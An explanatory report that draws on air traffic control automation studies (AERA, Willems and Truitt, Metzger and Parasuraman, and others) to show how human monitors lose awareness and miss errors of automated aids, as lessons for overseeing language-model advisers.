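# Lessons from air traffic control automation for overseeing AI advisory systems

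## What do air traffic controllers do, and what has been automated?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart and move them in good order between airports. They have worked with automated warnings since the 1970s, and later with software that predicts problems or proposes solutions. Psychologists, engineers and accident investigators have recorded how these aids changed the work. Organisations in other fields now give people a comparable role overseeing language-model advisers, which are systems built on a large language model that recommend actions to a person who decides. That person, the overseer, can reject the advice, but this helps only if he or she notices when it is wrong. What can these organisations learn from air traffic control about this kind of oversight, and how can they find out whether their own oversight works?

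### One flight through a sector

Controllers divide airspace into sectors, and in the centres that handle aircraft between airports, two people usually work each sector together. *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies* (Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues, 2015) describes how a Swedish centre splits the job. When an airliner approaches a sector at 35,000 feet, the planning controller deals with it first, often before it appears on the radar display. The planner talks to neighbouring sectors, never to pilots, and tries to make sure the incoming traffic won't surprise the other controller. If the airliner will arrive at an awkward height, the planner can ask the previous sector to deliver it higher or lower.

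Once the airliner crosses the boundary, the radar controller (called the executive controller in Sweden) takes over. The controller speaks to the crew and issues clearances, the instructions that permit a pilot to fly a given route or height. The controller's first duty is to maintain separation, the minimum horizontal or vertical distance between aircraft. In cruising airspace under radar, aircraft must usually be either at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.

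Suppose a second aircraft is flying at the same height on a track that crosses the airliner's. The two are in conflict, meaning they will lose separation if nobody acts. To find the conflict by hand, the radar controller scans the display and reads the block of text beside each symbol, which gives the aircraft's identity, height and speed. Pairs staying level at different heights need no more thought, but the controller must check a climbing or descending aircraft against traffic at every level it will pass through. For the remaining pairs, the controller mentally projects both tracks forward and judges how close they will come. The controller then chooses a solution, such as turning one aircraft or changing its height or speed, that does not create a new conflict with a third. The controller speaks the clearance, listens to the pilot repeat it, records it, and looks back shortly afterwards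 to check that the aircraft is following it, while giving other flights the same attention.

### The automated aids

Much of the automation in a control room is no longer recognized as automation. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), by an expert panel that advised the US government, defines automation as a device or system that does all or part of something a person used to do. By that definition, the radar display includes a lot of automation. Controllers once wrote flight data on paper strips by hand, and could identify a blip by asking the pilot to turn and watching which blip changed direction. Computers now attach the aircraft's identity and height to each symbol. Since the 1970s, they have also handed aircraft from one sector to the next without a conversation between controllers, which the panel considered a clear benefit for workload.

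Even modest aids had side effects, though. In dense traffic the text blocks overlap, so designers wrote software to move them apart. Controllers who had used the blocks' positions as a quick guide to where the aircraft were could then make mistakes, because the two no longer reliably matched.

The aids that matter most for oversight are those that warn, predict or advise. A conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation. A minimum safe altitude warning alerts the controller that an aircraft is too low for nearby terrain or obstacles. Both existed when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, set out its plans in *The AERA Concept* (1981), and both are in daily use. They are a last defence for cases that the controllers' planning has missed.

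Medium-term conflict detection works earlier, predicting conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead so that controllers can prevent them. In the Swedish centre, where it is also in daily use, one window plots each predicted conflict by the time remaining and by how close the aircraft will come, with an alert in red when the predicted distance is under 10 nautical miles. A second tool draws an aircraft's route and colours the stretches where conflicts are predicted. The software relies on what controllers have typed into the system, and its predictions can be wrong. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a predicted conflict between two aircraft at the same level, although one is slower and the gap between them will never close. This is a false alert, but the controller has to examine it to find out that no conflict would have occurred.

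Controllers largely decide for themselves how much to rely on such a tool. The Swedish researchers began their work after a run of separation losses and very late detections in 2011 and 2012, and found that nobody had specified in detail how controllers should combine the tool with their own scan of the radar. Formally, the tools had no authority, and the controllers made every decision and remained responsible for detecting conflicts. But a busy controller does not always have time both to check every conflict the software reports and to keep searching independently.

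Arrival sequencing software helps merge many flights into one stream for a runway. It works out an order and a time for each aircraft, and some versions also advise on descents or final approach spacing. In 1997 the main American suite of such tools was in field trials or close to deployment. Arrival schedulers have since become routine at busy airports. They overlap with traffic flow management, which adjusts schedules and routes to keep demand within capacity and is a separate job from keeping two particular aircraft apart.

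A resolution advisory goes furthest, because it suggests how to solve a conflict. Pilots have had such advice for decades from the collision avoidance system in the cockpit, but controllers mostly have not. Advice for controllers, and software that solves conflicts by itself, have largely been confined to human-in-the-loop simulations, in which people work simulated traffic on realistic equipment. In early 2010, for example, Prevot, Homola and colleagues had fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors work heavy simulated traffic at NASA's Ames Research Center, in three-hour scenarios, while automation handled separation. Most of the evidence on how controllers treat automated advice therefore comes from simulators, while the evidence on warnings also comes from working control rooms.

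### Degree of automation

How much work a conflict leaves for the controller depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the panel's second report, uses separate scales for gathering information, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scale for choosing an action runs from 1, where the computer gives no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. Here is the airliner's conflict at four levels of automation.

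| What the machine does | What the controller still does | Level of decision automation |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the two aircraft in red on the display | Judges whether the danger is real, devises a solution, speaks the clearance | 1 (the help is with information only) |
| Lists a few workable solutions | Picks one or finds another, speaks the clearance | 3 |
| Suggests one solution: turn the airliner right | Accepts or rejects it, then speaks the clearance or sends it with a keystroke | 4 |
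| Sends the turn to the airliner by data link and then informs the controller | Notices if the turn was wrong and countermands it | 7 |

Levels 5 and 6, which fall between the last two rows, sound alike. At level 5 the machine acts only if the controller approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the controller objects within a set time. A distracted controller causes a delay at level 5, but at level 6 lets a bad solution go out to the aircraft.

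### The plans of the 1980s and the case against monitors

The FAA's plan for AERA, originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, aimed near the top of this scale. Computers would project flight plans 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find conflicts, work out solutions and send them to the aircraft unless a controller intervened. The controller would manage the system and step in only in exceptional cases. The FAA said the controller was "not in the loop" for the control of aircraft and did not even have to monitor clearances.

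Automation was attractive partly because it could save money. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reported in *Airport and Air Traffic Control System* (1982) that each controller might handle twice as many aircraft, and that one estimate put the saving in operating costs at $300 million a year. Safety was another reason to automate, since controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting, inattention and poor coordination, accounted for about 60 percent of the cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed. Much of the work was repetitive and required constant vigilance, which is harder for people than for computers because people get bored.

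The FAA's planners asked whether a person can effectively monitor a process in which he or she is not closely involved. They thought this would not be a major problem because controllers would still settle some isolated conflicts and review traffic flows, and if the system failed, clearances prepared in advance would keep traffic stable until people or neighbouring centres could take over. They based this view on the system's design and cited no experiment.

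OTA's *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* describes an objection from a 1981 study by Robert Wesson and colleagues at the Rand Corporation, a research institute. They argued that controllers who no longer took an active part in an automated system would not know the traffic well enough to detect and analyse its errors in time. They proposed "shared control", in which controllers would stay actively involved. The FAA replied that the automated system would be more reliable than one that actively involved people, and that beyond a certain point it made no sense to back up a machine with a less reliable human.

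That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a controller far less reliable than the machine can still improve safety. Suppose the machine makes a dangerous error in one conflict out of 10,000, and the controller misses one such error in ten. A dangerous error then gets through once in 100,000 conflicts, a tenfold improvement. The National Research Council panel made the general point in 1998 that a function is much more robust when two components must both fail before it does. But the benefit depends on the controller's miss rate, which the job itself may change. If long hours of passive watching raise it from one in ten to nine in ten, the controller adds almost no protection. Wesson and colleagues were in effect making a claim about this miss rate, and only measurement can show whether they were right.

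AERA never reached its final form, so nobody tested the monitoring question in full operation. Domogala, in *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, dates the start of its most ambitious phase to after the American controllers' strike of 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The FAA had already published the concept in March of that year, before the strike. AERA's computers were to come from a wider programme, the Advanced Automation System. Nelson (2024), an engineer who worked on the cost-benefit analysis, writes in the memoir *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* that Congress cancelled that system in 1994 although the analysis was favourable. The National Research Council says instead that, after delays and other problems, the programme was divided that year into smaller projects to replace ageing equipment.

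Members of the House aviation subcommittee also feared that automation would marginalize controllers and leave them unable to take over during a disruption. The FAA asked for an independent review, and in the autumn of 1994 the National Research Council set up the panel that wrote the 1997 and 1998 reports.

In 1998, the National Research Council's panel recommended human-centred automation, in which designers choose what to automate by considering where people are weak and where they are strong. Designers should develop the tools with users and specialists in human performance, test them in careful human-in-the-loop simulations, introduce them gradually and watch closely what happens in service. According to the panel, controllers are poor at noticing rare and unexpected events, tend to see what they expect to see, and struggle to project several flight paths at once or to hold much in working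 memory. They are good at solving new problems when they have accurate information in front of them. Detecting rare events, the first weakness on the panel's list, is a large part of the work left to a person supervising a reliable machine.

In 1998 a National Research Council panel favoured a high degree of automation where uncertainty and risk are low, as in handing an aircraft to the next sector. For riskier tasks, it recommended that the machine do no more than suggest one preferred action and that the controller carry it out by hand or voice, because having to speak a clearance encourages a person to review it. The panel did not rule out more automation for these tasks, but asked that any such design first guard against controllers losing vigilance, awareness and skills. It also said that recovery from a failure should not depend on skills that are likely to fade.

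### Measuring workload and awareness

Claims about how automation affects controllers rest on two measurements, neither of which is simple. One is workload, the mental effort a task demands. Researchers most often measure it by asking controllers to rate their effort on a scale, either every few minutes or at the end of a run. NASA's Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, has separate ratings for mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other factors. Other researchers record heart rate or pupil size, or give controllers a small second task, such as answering a signal, and treat slow answers as a sign that they have little capacity left.

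Counting errors is not enough to measure workload, because skilled controllers change how they work as traffic builds up. Their results can look the same while their spare capacity is running out. For this reason, the National Research Council panel asked in 1997 for measures of workload alongside performance. It wanted these to cover quiet periods too, because studies had linked controllers' errors to low load as well as high.

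Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the traffic and what will happen next. In one common method of measuring it, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks where certain aircraft are or which pair will come into conflict. The freeze interrupts the work, and after the first one people may start memorising. In another method, the controller answers questions while the traffic keeps moving, and the experimenter measures how long the answers take. Eye tracking disturbs people least but is harder to interpret. Lundberg and colleagues could see when a controller looked at the conflict window, but not whether the controller learned of the conflict there or had already spotted it on the radar. To find out more, they had to go through eight episodes fixation by fixation.

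Their study illustrates the strengths and limits of small simulations. Twelve controllers with 9 to 38 years of experience worked in pairs at a position identical to a real one, during their regular competence checks, while staff played the pilots. In simulations like this, researchers can introduce equipment failures that would be too dangerous to introduce on real flights, and record in detail how experienced people respond. Such simulations give much weaker evidence of how common a behaviour is. Each controller's decisions also alter the traffic, so no two people in the Swedish study faced exactly the same conflicts. A session of an hour or two cannot reproduce months of uneventful work with a tool that is nearly always right.

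Surprise is hard to simulate because people in an experiment know that something may go wrong and watch for it. In 1998, the National Research Council panel called for research on how to estimate reaction times in real operations from those measured in experiments. Until someone works that out, it is safer to treat reaction times from simulators as the optimistic end of the range.

Small samples also make a result of "no difference" hard to interpret. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tested whether relying on a computer leads to complacency, by which they meant a feeling of security that dulls attention. Sixteen controllers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours and pressed a button whenever an aircraft's height went out of limits. Half of them then corrected the height themselves. The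 other half had to act only if the computer failed to, which it never did. The second group was somewhat slower to notice the changes, but the difference was not statistically significant. With eight people in each group, the test could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one and a half standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a real and worrying difference. Thackray and Touchstone saw two other possibilities: that both versions of the task were already so passive that the computer's help made no difference, or that trained controllers can stay attentive even with little to do. They thought untrained people might have shown a difference, but they had tested only controllers on the computer-led version.

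## What happens to workload and awareness when controllers monitor instead of control?

Thackray and Touchstone could not determine whether computer help reduces a controller's attention, partly because both of their groups did little but watch for two hours. A clearer test has the same people control traffic in one session and watch it in another. The FAA ran one in the late 1990s while preparing for Free Flight, a plan to give airlines more freedom to choose and change their routes. In the most ambitious version of the plan, pilots would keep their own aircraft apart and the controller would check that they did.

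### Controlling traffic and watching it

For *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) recruited 16 working controllers from 12 American centres and taught them an invented, easy-to-learn sector. After four practice runs, each controller worked four 30-minute test runs. In two, the controller worked as usual, talking to pilots and issuing clearances. In the other two, the controller watched a recording of traffic that an expert had already handled. Nobody spoke to pilots, and aircraft passed to the next sector automatically. The researchers told controllers to monitor, but kept the instruction vague to see what they would do. Each role had a light run, with a new aircraft about every two minutes, and a heavy run, with one every minute.

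Every five minutes, when a tone sounded, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10. About as often, an experimenter telephoned them with a question about the traffic. Half the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and half were about the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. The radar display stayed on, so the controllers could always look up the answer. The researchers used response time to measure situation awareness, since a controller who knows the traffic should find the answer faster. After each run, the controllers also matched the aircraft's labels to their radar symbols from memory and rated their own awareness.

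| Average result | Monitoring, light traffic | Monitoring, heavy traffic | Controlling, light traffic | Controlling, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Seconds to answer a question about the present | 2.7 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Seconds to answer a question about the future | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Labels put back correctly | 52% | 37% | 64% | 43% |
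| Own rating of overall awareness (1 to 10) | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Monitoring was much easier than active control. In heavy traffic, the workload rating was less than half as high, and controllers picked up the telephone sooner, which suggests they had spare capacity. Workload rose gradually over the half hour of active control but stayed flat during monitoring.

The abstract reports that awareness was lower under monitoring, but the timed questions show this only in heavy traffic, where monitoring controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as they did in any other run. In light traffic, they answered equally quickly whether monitoring or controlling, and response times for questions about the future did not differ at either traffic level. Memory was somewhat worse after monitoring at both traffic levels. This matters less than it might seem because a controller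 with a working display seldom needs to recall labels, and earlier studies had found that controllers remember which aircraft is higher better than they remember either one's exact height.

The controllers did not notice the loss. In the heavy monitoring run, where their answers were slowest, they rated their overall awareness at 7.4 on average, against 6.2 when they controlled heavy traffic themselves. The difference did not reach the study's threshold for significance, but there is no sign that they felt less aware. Perhaps they assumed they were following the traffic well because the task felt easy. An organisation that asks its overseers how aware they feel may therefore get a reassuring answer when their awareness has fallen.

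Watching where controllers look may not help much either. Their eyes rested on the radar display about 310 times every five minutes in both roles, but they apparently took in less of the traffic when monitoring. In heavy traffic, the order of their glances was more predictable when they were monitoring than when they were controlling. Willems and Truitt suspected that monitoring controllers were looking wherever something happened on the screen instead of following a plan.

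The main result rests on only three questions about the present per controller in each run. Each run had its own traffic and questions, so one awkward question in the heavy monitoring run could have caused much of the delay. The significance test also treated the 48 answers in each condition as if they came from 48 people, although 16 people gave three each, which makes the result look firmer than it is.

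The measures disagree about active control too. By the timed questions, heavy traffic did no harm to controllers who were in charge of it. But two experts who watched over their shoulders rated both their awareness and their planning distinctly lower in heavy traffic than in light. The controllers also gave each aircraft more height changes, which suggests that they were planning less. A quick answer about which aircraft is higher shows that someone can find a fact, and a person can do that while losing track of the wider plan. (The experts may also have expected heavy traffic to look worse, as the researchers acknowledged.)

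The monitoring runs also contained nothing for the controller to catch, so they cannot show whether slower answers would have led to missed conflicts. A later simulation measured conflict detection directly, with eighteen controllers working Free Flight traffic at moderate and high levels, sometimes with active control and sometimes as passive monitors. Heavy traffic and passive monitoring each made them worse at detecting conflicts. This result agrees with the earlier finding, and it is stronger evidence that monitoring impairs performance because it comes from a different group of controllers and a measure much closer to safety.

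The researchers recommended that future systems leave authority for separation with the controller. That seems sensible, but a controller with full authority can still spend the day watching the system do all the work.

One long-standing explanation for why controllers are less aware of traffic when they monitor is that people remember what they have done themselves better than what others have done for them. To issue a clearance, a controller has to look at the flight, compare it with its neighbours, choose an action and check that the pilot complies. Each step refreshes the controller's knowledge of the traffic. A controller who only monitors can skip these steps, and has little reason to plan actions that nobody will carry out.

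A rival view is that relieving people of routine work frees their attention for the traffic. Experiments with paper flight strips support this view. *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study* (Koenig, 1996) describes FAA simulations in which controllers worked without the strips, which many of them considered indispensable. The controllers spent more time watching the radar display and called up flight plans on screen more often. They took longer to grant pilots' requests, but the researchers found no difference in performance or perceived workload.

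These findings may differ because controllers without strips did less record-keeping but still made every decision, whereas the monitors in the FAA experiment no longer made the decisions. If this explanation is right, whether the person still has to think about each case matters more than how much work the machine takes away.

### Do aids reduce work or move it?

Most aids take over only one part of the job, usually prediction, so the controller still does much more than monitor. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested an aid of this kind with another 16 controllers, working in pairs. Each pair had a radar controller and a data controller. The data controller did much the same job as the planner in the Swedish centre, telephoning neighbouring sectors and handing over aircraft, and also helped at the radar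 display when traffic built up.

The pairs used three sets of equipment. The first was paper flight strips. The second replaced the strips with an electronic list that marked aircraft with a predicted conflict. The third was full medium-term conflict detection, with a map of the predicted conflicts and a way to test a new route, speed or height before issuing it. This tool had its own screen at the data controller's position. Every controller worked at both positions with all three sets of equipment, in light traffic and in traffic heavier than they were used to.

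According to the abstract, more automation raised workload and lowered situation awareness. The detailed results are more mixed.

| Measure | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Average workload rating during the run | Rose slightly with more automation, but not significantly |
| Highest workload rating during the run | Significantly higher with the full tool than with the electronic list; neither differed significantly from paper |
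| Controllers' own account of how hard they worked | Significantly harder with the full tool than with paper |
| Correct answers about the whole sector, such as which aircraft were not following their clearances | Fell with more automation, but not significantly |
| Speed of answers about the current state of pairs of aircraft | Somewhat faster with the full tool than with the list, but not significantly; paper did not differ from either |
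| Expert observer's rating of awareness | No effect |

There is no evidence here that the aid reduced workload, and there is modest evidence that it increased workload at the busiest moments. The evidence that it lowered awareness is weak. The expert's rating is weak evidence either way, because the expert mostly watched the radar controller, whose equipment had hardly changed.

The same people gave faster answers about the current traffic, and more correct answers about the whole sector, when they sat at the radar position than when they sat beside it as the data controller. This fits the comparison between controlling and monitoring, since the data controller follows traffic that somebody else is directing. But the data controller also has other duties that draw attention away from the radar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of involvement.

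None of the 16 had used the tool before, and they had only a few days of training and practice. Finding information on an unfamiliar screen takes conscious effort, which may fade with practice, and Willems and Heiney could not tell how long the extra workload would last. Anyone who measures an aid in its first weeks has the same problem. They may reject a good tool too early or, if novelty makes people unusually careful, approve a bad one.

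In the study, the computer took over predicting conflicts, but each prediction gave the data controller a series of small tasks. The controller had to notice that the list marked an aircraft, then open another window to find out which other aircraft was involved, because the list did not show it. The controller then judged whether the conflict mattered, devised a solution, tested it on the tool and telephoned the neighbouring sector to arrange it.

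Meanwhile, some older work went undone. Data controllers normally spend a lot of time separating text blocks that overlap on the radar display so that the radar controller can read them. With the tool, they looked less at the radar and more at the new screen, and they moved fewer blocks. The radar controllers did not make up the difference. A workload questionnaire would probably not reveal this loss, because dropping a task does not visibly increase anyone's work.

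The tool also helped least in heavy traffic, when the pairs most needed help. In light traffic, data controllers with the full tool had longer telephone conversations with neighbouring sectors, apparently because they had time to work out solutions in detail. In heavy traffic, the calls became shorter because the radar controller needed them to help watch the traffic. Controllers also said that they trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, although its algorithms had not changed. Willems and Heiney suggested bringing in the data controller before a busy period, so that the pair could resolve conflicts while there was still time. Controllers from centres that already used a prototype doubted that this would work because, in their experience, people waited until aircraft were in their own sector before acting.

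Software that predicts conflicts does not reduce some of a controller's work. Each pilot calls when entering the sector, and the controller has to answer and later tell the pilot to change to the next frequency. In the simulation, more traffic meant more calls. Automating the easiest flights also saves limited work, because controllers already pay little attention to flights that cause no problems. A machine that handles 40 percent of the aircraft may therefore save much less than 40 percent of the work.

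Pilots had this problem earlier. In 1980s surveys cited by Willems and Heiney, a significant number said that cockpit automation had not reduced their workload and had increased it during critical parts of a flight, and complained that they had to keep scanning it. Later work found that people under pressure often switched automation off. Because cockpit automation flies the aircraft, this evidence applies only partly to a controller's conflict list. But starting an aid or checking what it is doing takes effort in any setting, and busy people have the least effort to spare.

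Other trials have been more favourable. In a simulation of Hungarian airspace, five controllers reported less workload and better awareness when they used software that tracked their eyes and guided their attention with visual cues. The difference from the American result has at least three possible reasons. The cues were meant to direct the controller's own scan, whereas the American tool gave the data controller a second screen to look after. The sample was also small. Finally, the benefit was self-reported, and in the FAA monitoring experiment controllers' reports did not show a loss of awareness that other measures detected.

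The degree of automation also matters. Endsley and Kaber (1999), as summarised by Willems and Heiney, compared ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic, in laboratory experiments outside air traffic control. People performed best when the machine helped to carry out actions they had chosen themselves, and worse when they and the machine generated options together. After a failure, people recovered better from levels that had required them to carry out part of the task.

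Yet workload was lower and awareness better at some of the higher levels of automation, which conflicts with the view that awareness must fall steadily as automation rises. This is possibly because a person freed from a demanding manual task has more time to look around, at least while the automation works. High awareness during normal operation is not the same as quick recovery after a failure, so a study that measures only one of them can be misleading.

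### The tool's conflicts and the controller's own search

Controllers who still make every decision can lose track of traffic if using an aid leaves them too little time to look elsewhere. Losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 raised this suspicion because they happened while the conflict detection tool was working as designed. To explain them, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) suggested in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* that the time controllers spend examining the tool's conflicts may reduce the time they have to search for conflicts themselves.

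In one eye-tracking recording that Lundberg and colleagues analysed in 2015, a controller entered a change to a flight, and the tool's conflict window immediately showed two predicted conflicts for that aircraft. One of the other aircraft had not yet appeared on the radar. The controller began examining one of the conflicts 80 seconds later. She looked at the window, then at one of the aircraft on the radar display, and then followed the coloured route lines to see where the two flights would meet. This took five seconds, and her eyes stopped in 14 places.

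That is quick, and a single check does little harm. But in another recording the window showed four conflicts at once, and the planner spent six seconds and 19 fixations on the part of the display that concerned one of them. At that rate, checking all four would take more than 20 seconds, in which time an airliner at cruising speed covers about three nautical miles. While controllers examine one pair of aircraft, they are not searching the rest of the sector. False alerts take up time in the same way. When controllers return to the wider search, the traffic has moved and some of what they knew is out of date.

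The lost search time matters because the window shows only conflicts that the software has already detected. The controller's own search might reveal a conflict that the software has missed, for instance because nobody typed in a change of height. If monitoring the window takes up the time for that search, the controller checks the software's findings carefully but is poorly placed to catch what it missed. To an observer, this can seem like excellent supervision, since the controller deals promptly with everything on the list.

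Not everyone worked from the list. One planner was busy at the far end of the sector when a conflict appeared, examined it 90 seconds later through the route display, and only then looked at the conflict window. Later the same planner opened the routes for an aircraft with two predicted conflicts, but the planner's gaze followed only one of them. A controller who scans the traffic before checking the tool keeps a more independent view of it, but may overlook something the tool has found. How much each controller relied on their own scan or on the tool probably changed from minute to minute.

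In the runs where controllers had both the route display and the conflict window, the route display accounted for only 2.7 percent of their fixations on average, and never more than 4.2 percent. In runs with many climbing and descending aircraft, where they had no conflict window, the figure was 0.2 percent. These figures understate the time the tools take, because they leave out time spent looking at the conflict window and at the aircraft that the alerts concerned. Still, the tools are unlikely to take much time away from the controller's search most of the time. If they do so at all, it is probably during short busy spells when several alerts arrive together.

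The recordings also come from simulated competence checks, and nobody tracked the eyes of the controllers involved in the actual losses of separation. The trade-off is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of those events. In 2014 the researchers called the issue far from resolved.

### Too little to do, and then too much

In the FAA experiment, controllers who were monitoring maintained awareness well in light traffic but struggled to in heavy traffic. Underload, or having too little to do to stay engaged, is a real concern for anyone who supervises a reliable machine, but it does not explain this result very well. It should have reduced awareness most in light traffic, where monitoring took the least effort. More likely, controllers could follow a few aircraft by looking, but with many aircraft they depended on the knowledge that comes from dealing with each one.

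Boredom also tends to take longer to set in than the experiment allowed. In simulated and real radar and sonar work, attention has usually declined only after a long spell, such as two hours, although at least one study found a decline much sooner. A 30-minute run can therefore be too short to show this effect. The loss of awareness that Willems and Truitt measured came early, so short monitoring shifts alone cannot prevent it, and longer shifts may well add boredom as a separate problem.

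Controllers in the FAA experiment found monitoring easy, but laboratory studies that Willems and Heiney cite found that watching for a long time for something that matters is tiring, and that people rate it as hard work. The difference is probably in what the tasks demanded. The FAA's controllers had no particular event to detect and nothing depended on them, while people in vigilance experiments have to keep looking for a signal that seldom comes. So a low workload rating from someone in a monitoring job may mean that the job is easy, or that the person has stopped doing the difficult part of it.

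The greatest danger comes when the automation fails or reaches its limits and the person has to take over. In heavy traffic, the workload ratings were 3.0 for monitoring and 6.4 for control. A controller who takes over then faces roughly that increase within moments, while also having to rebuild a picture of the traffic. The 6.4 comes from people who had been in control from the start, so the first minutes of a real takeover would probably be worse.

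Suppose a controller who has been monitoring must establish ten facts about the traffic, one after another, before acting safely, and each takes 3.2 seconds longer than it would for someone already in control, which is the gap in the FAA experiment. That adds 32 seconds. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close by about 8.5 nautical miles, more than the separation minimum of 5 miles. The number of facts is invented, and a good controller would start with the most urgent pair of aircraft, but a few extra seconds per fact can add up to a serious delay.

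Controllers normally take over a sector after a briefing from the person leaving the position, and the FAA's simulations began the same way. During the first five minutes, the controllers rated their workload lower and made more and shorter fixations, as if they were checking what they had just heard. When automation fails without warning, the controller taking over gets no briefing. They have to work out the traffic from the display and also find out what the machine had already done and was about to do.

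AERA's solution to this, clearances prepared in advance, would have given controllers more time, but it might also have made it harder for them to take over. In Endsley and Kaber's laboratory experiments, people recovered more slowly from a failure when the automation had let them line up targets well in advance. Presumably they were already thinking about later problems and had to bring their attention back to the present.

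Time alone does not help if the traffic is too heavy for a person to handle. Much of the case for automation was that each controller could manage more aircraft. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft by hand and supervises 30 with the machine's help. If the machine fails, that controller cannot take over all 30, even with perfect awareness. The sector would immediately need more staff or a quick way to reduce traffic. An operator that uses automation to raise capacity therefore has to decide beforehand how much work it can hand back to people, and how fast.

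## Do controllers miss conflicts when an automated aid fails?

When automation shuts down completely, the controller at least knows it. But a conflict aid can also fail without any sign, by leaving one pair of aircraft off its list or suggesting a turn that solves one conflict and creates another. The controller then has to notice the error during ordinary work. In at least one experiment, experienced controllers were worse at noticing conflicts with a faulty aid than with no aid at all.

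### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Complacency concerns how people spread their attention over hours of work, and it can lead to automation bias, which is an error in a particular case. But the two do not always occur together. A controller who hardly ever checks the aid makes no such error as long as the aid is right. A careful controller may still accept a bad suggestion because it looks plausible and there is no time to work out a better one.

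One missed conflict is poor evidence of complacency, because nobody can check everything and it makes sense to check a reliable aid less often than an unreliable one. To call a controller complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often the controller should have checked the aid, which is much harder to establish than the number of missed conflicts.

The two forms of automation bias also put different demands on the controller. A controller can examine a wrong suggestion on the screen before acting on it. But when the aid misses a conflict, nothing on the screen prompts the controller to look, and only an independent search of the traffic will find it. Controllers who are good at rejecting bad suggestions may be no better than others at finding conflicts the aid missed.

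### Conflicts that the aid leaves out

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated Free Flight, where pilots keep their own aircraft apart. The controllers had an aid that looked for conflicts between pairs of aircraft. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

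Willems and Heiney found no such reduction in workload, perhaps because their controllers had more to do besides detecting conflicts. Under Free Flight, detecting conflicts is much of the controller's remaining work, so an aid that does it well removes a large part of that work.

The second result matters because controllers did worse with a faulty aid than with no aid. The aid had apparently displaced some of the searching they do when they know they are on their own. However, the finding concerns a single conflict, and some conflicts are much harder to see than others, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other traffic. Adding more failures to the study would not fully fix this, because controllers who have caught one of the aid's errors will start looking for the next.

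In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested controllers in mixed traffic, where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were not the controllers' responsibility. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. It fell even though they seem to have noticed the automation's faults, since they felt more confident about working without it when it was imperfect than when it was reliable.

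Rovira and Parasuraman also compared an aid that tended to miss conflicts with one that tended to give false alerts. Controllers did somewhat worse with the aid that missed conflicts, but the difference was only a marginal trend. Such a difference is plausible, since a false alert at least makes the controller look at the traffic. But the evidence is too weak to justify accepting more false alerts to avoid misses, especially since false alerts cause problems of their own.

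An aid can improve results overall while making controllers worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an aid misses 2 percent of conflicts and an unaided controller misses 10 percent. If the controller searches as thoroughly as before, and the two checks are independent, both miss the same conflict 0.2 percent of the time (10 percent of 2 percent). If the controller looks only when the aid reports something, the controller misses every conflict the aid misses, and the combined miss rate is 2 percent. Over 10,000 conflicts, that is 200 misses instead of 20, though still fewer than the 1,000 an unaided controller would miss.

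The 200 missed conflicts are far fewer than the 1,000 that the controller would miss alone, but ten times as many as would get through if the checks were independent. The controller is not catching any conflicts that the aid misses, but an operator who tracks only the overall miss rate will see it fall from 10 percent to 2 percent and may conclude that the two are working well together.

Even a diligent controller may miss far more than 10 percent of the conflicts that the aid misses, because the same thing can mislead both. For example, a controller may clear an aircraft to climb, forget to type the new height into the system, and later forget the climb as well. Both then miss any conflict the climb causes. If such cases led the controller to miss half of the conflicts the aid missed, 1 percent of all conflicts would get past both. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who checks a machine's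 work, including the overseer of a language-model adviser.

### Wrong suggestions

A resolution advisory can be wrong in a way that is hard to notice when looking only at the conflict it is meant to solve. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore with 48 people with air traffic control experience. They worked through several blocks of traffic with an aid whose suggestions were always right. The aid then suggested a manoeuvre, such as a climb, that would solve the reported conflict but bring the aircraft too close to a third one. On this first failure, the participants resolved considerably fewer conflicts than when the suggestions were right.

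To catch the error, participants had to look beyond the two aircraft the aid had pointed out. They also had to work out heights from a radar display that shows traffic from above and gives height only as text. The half who had an extra display showing the traffic from the side coped much better with the first failure and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. This suggests that complacency was only part of the problem. Some participants may have been willing to check the suggestion but found it too hard with the display they had.

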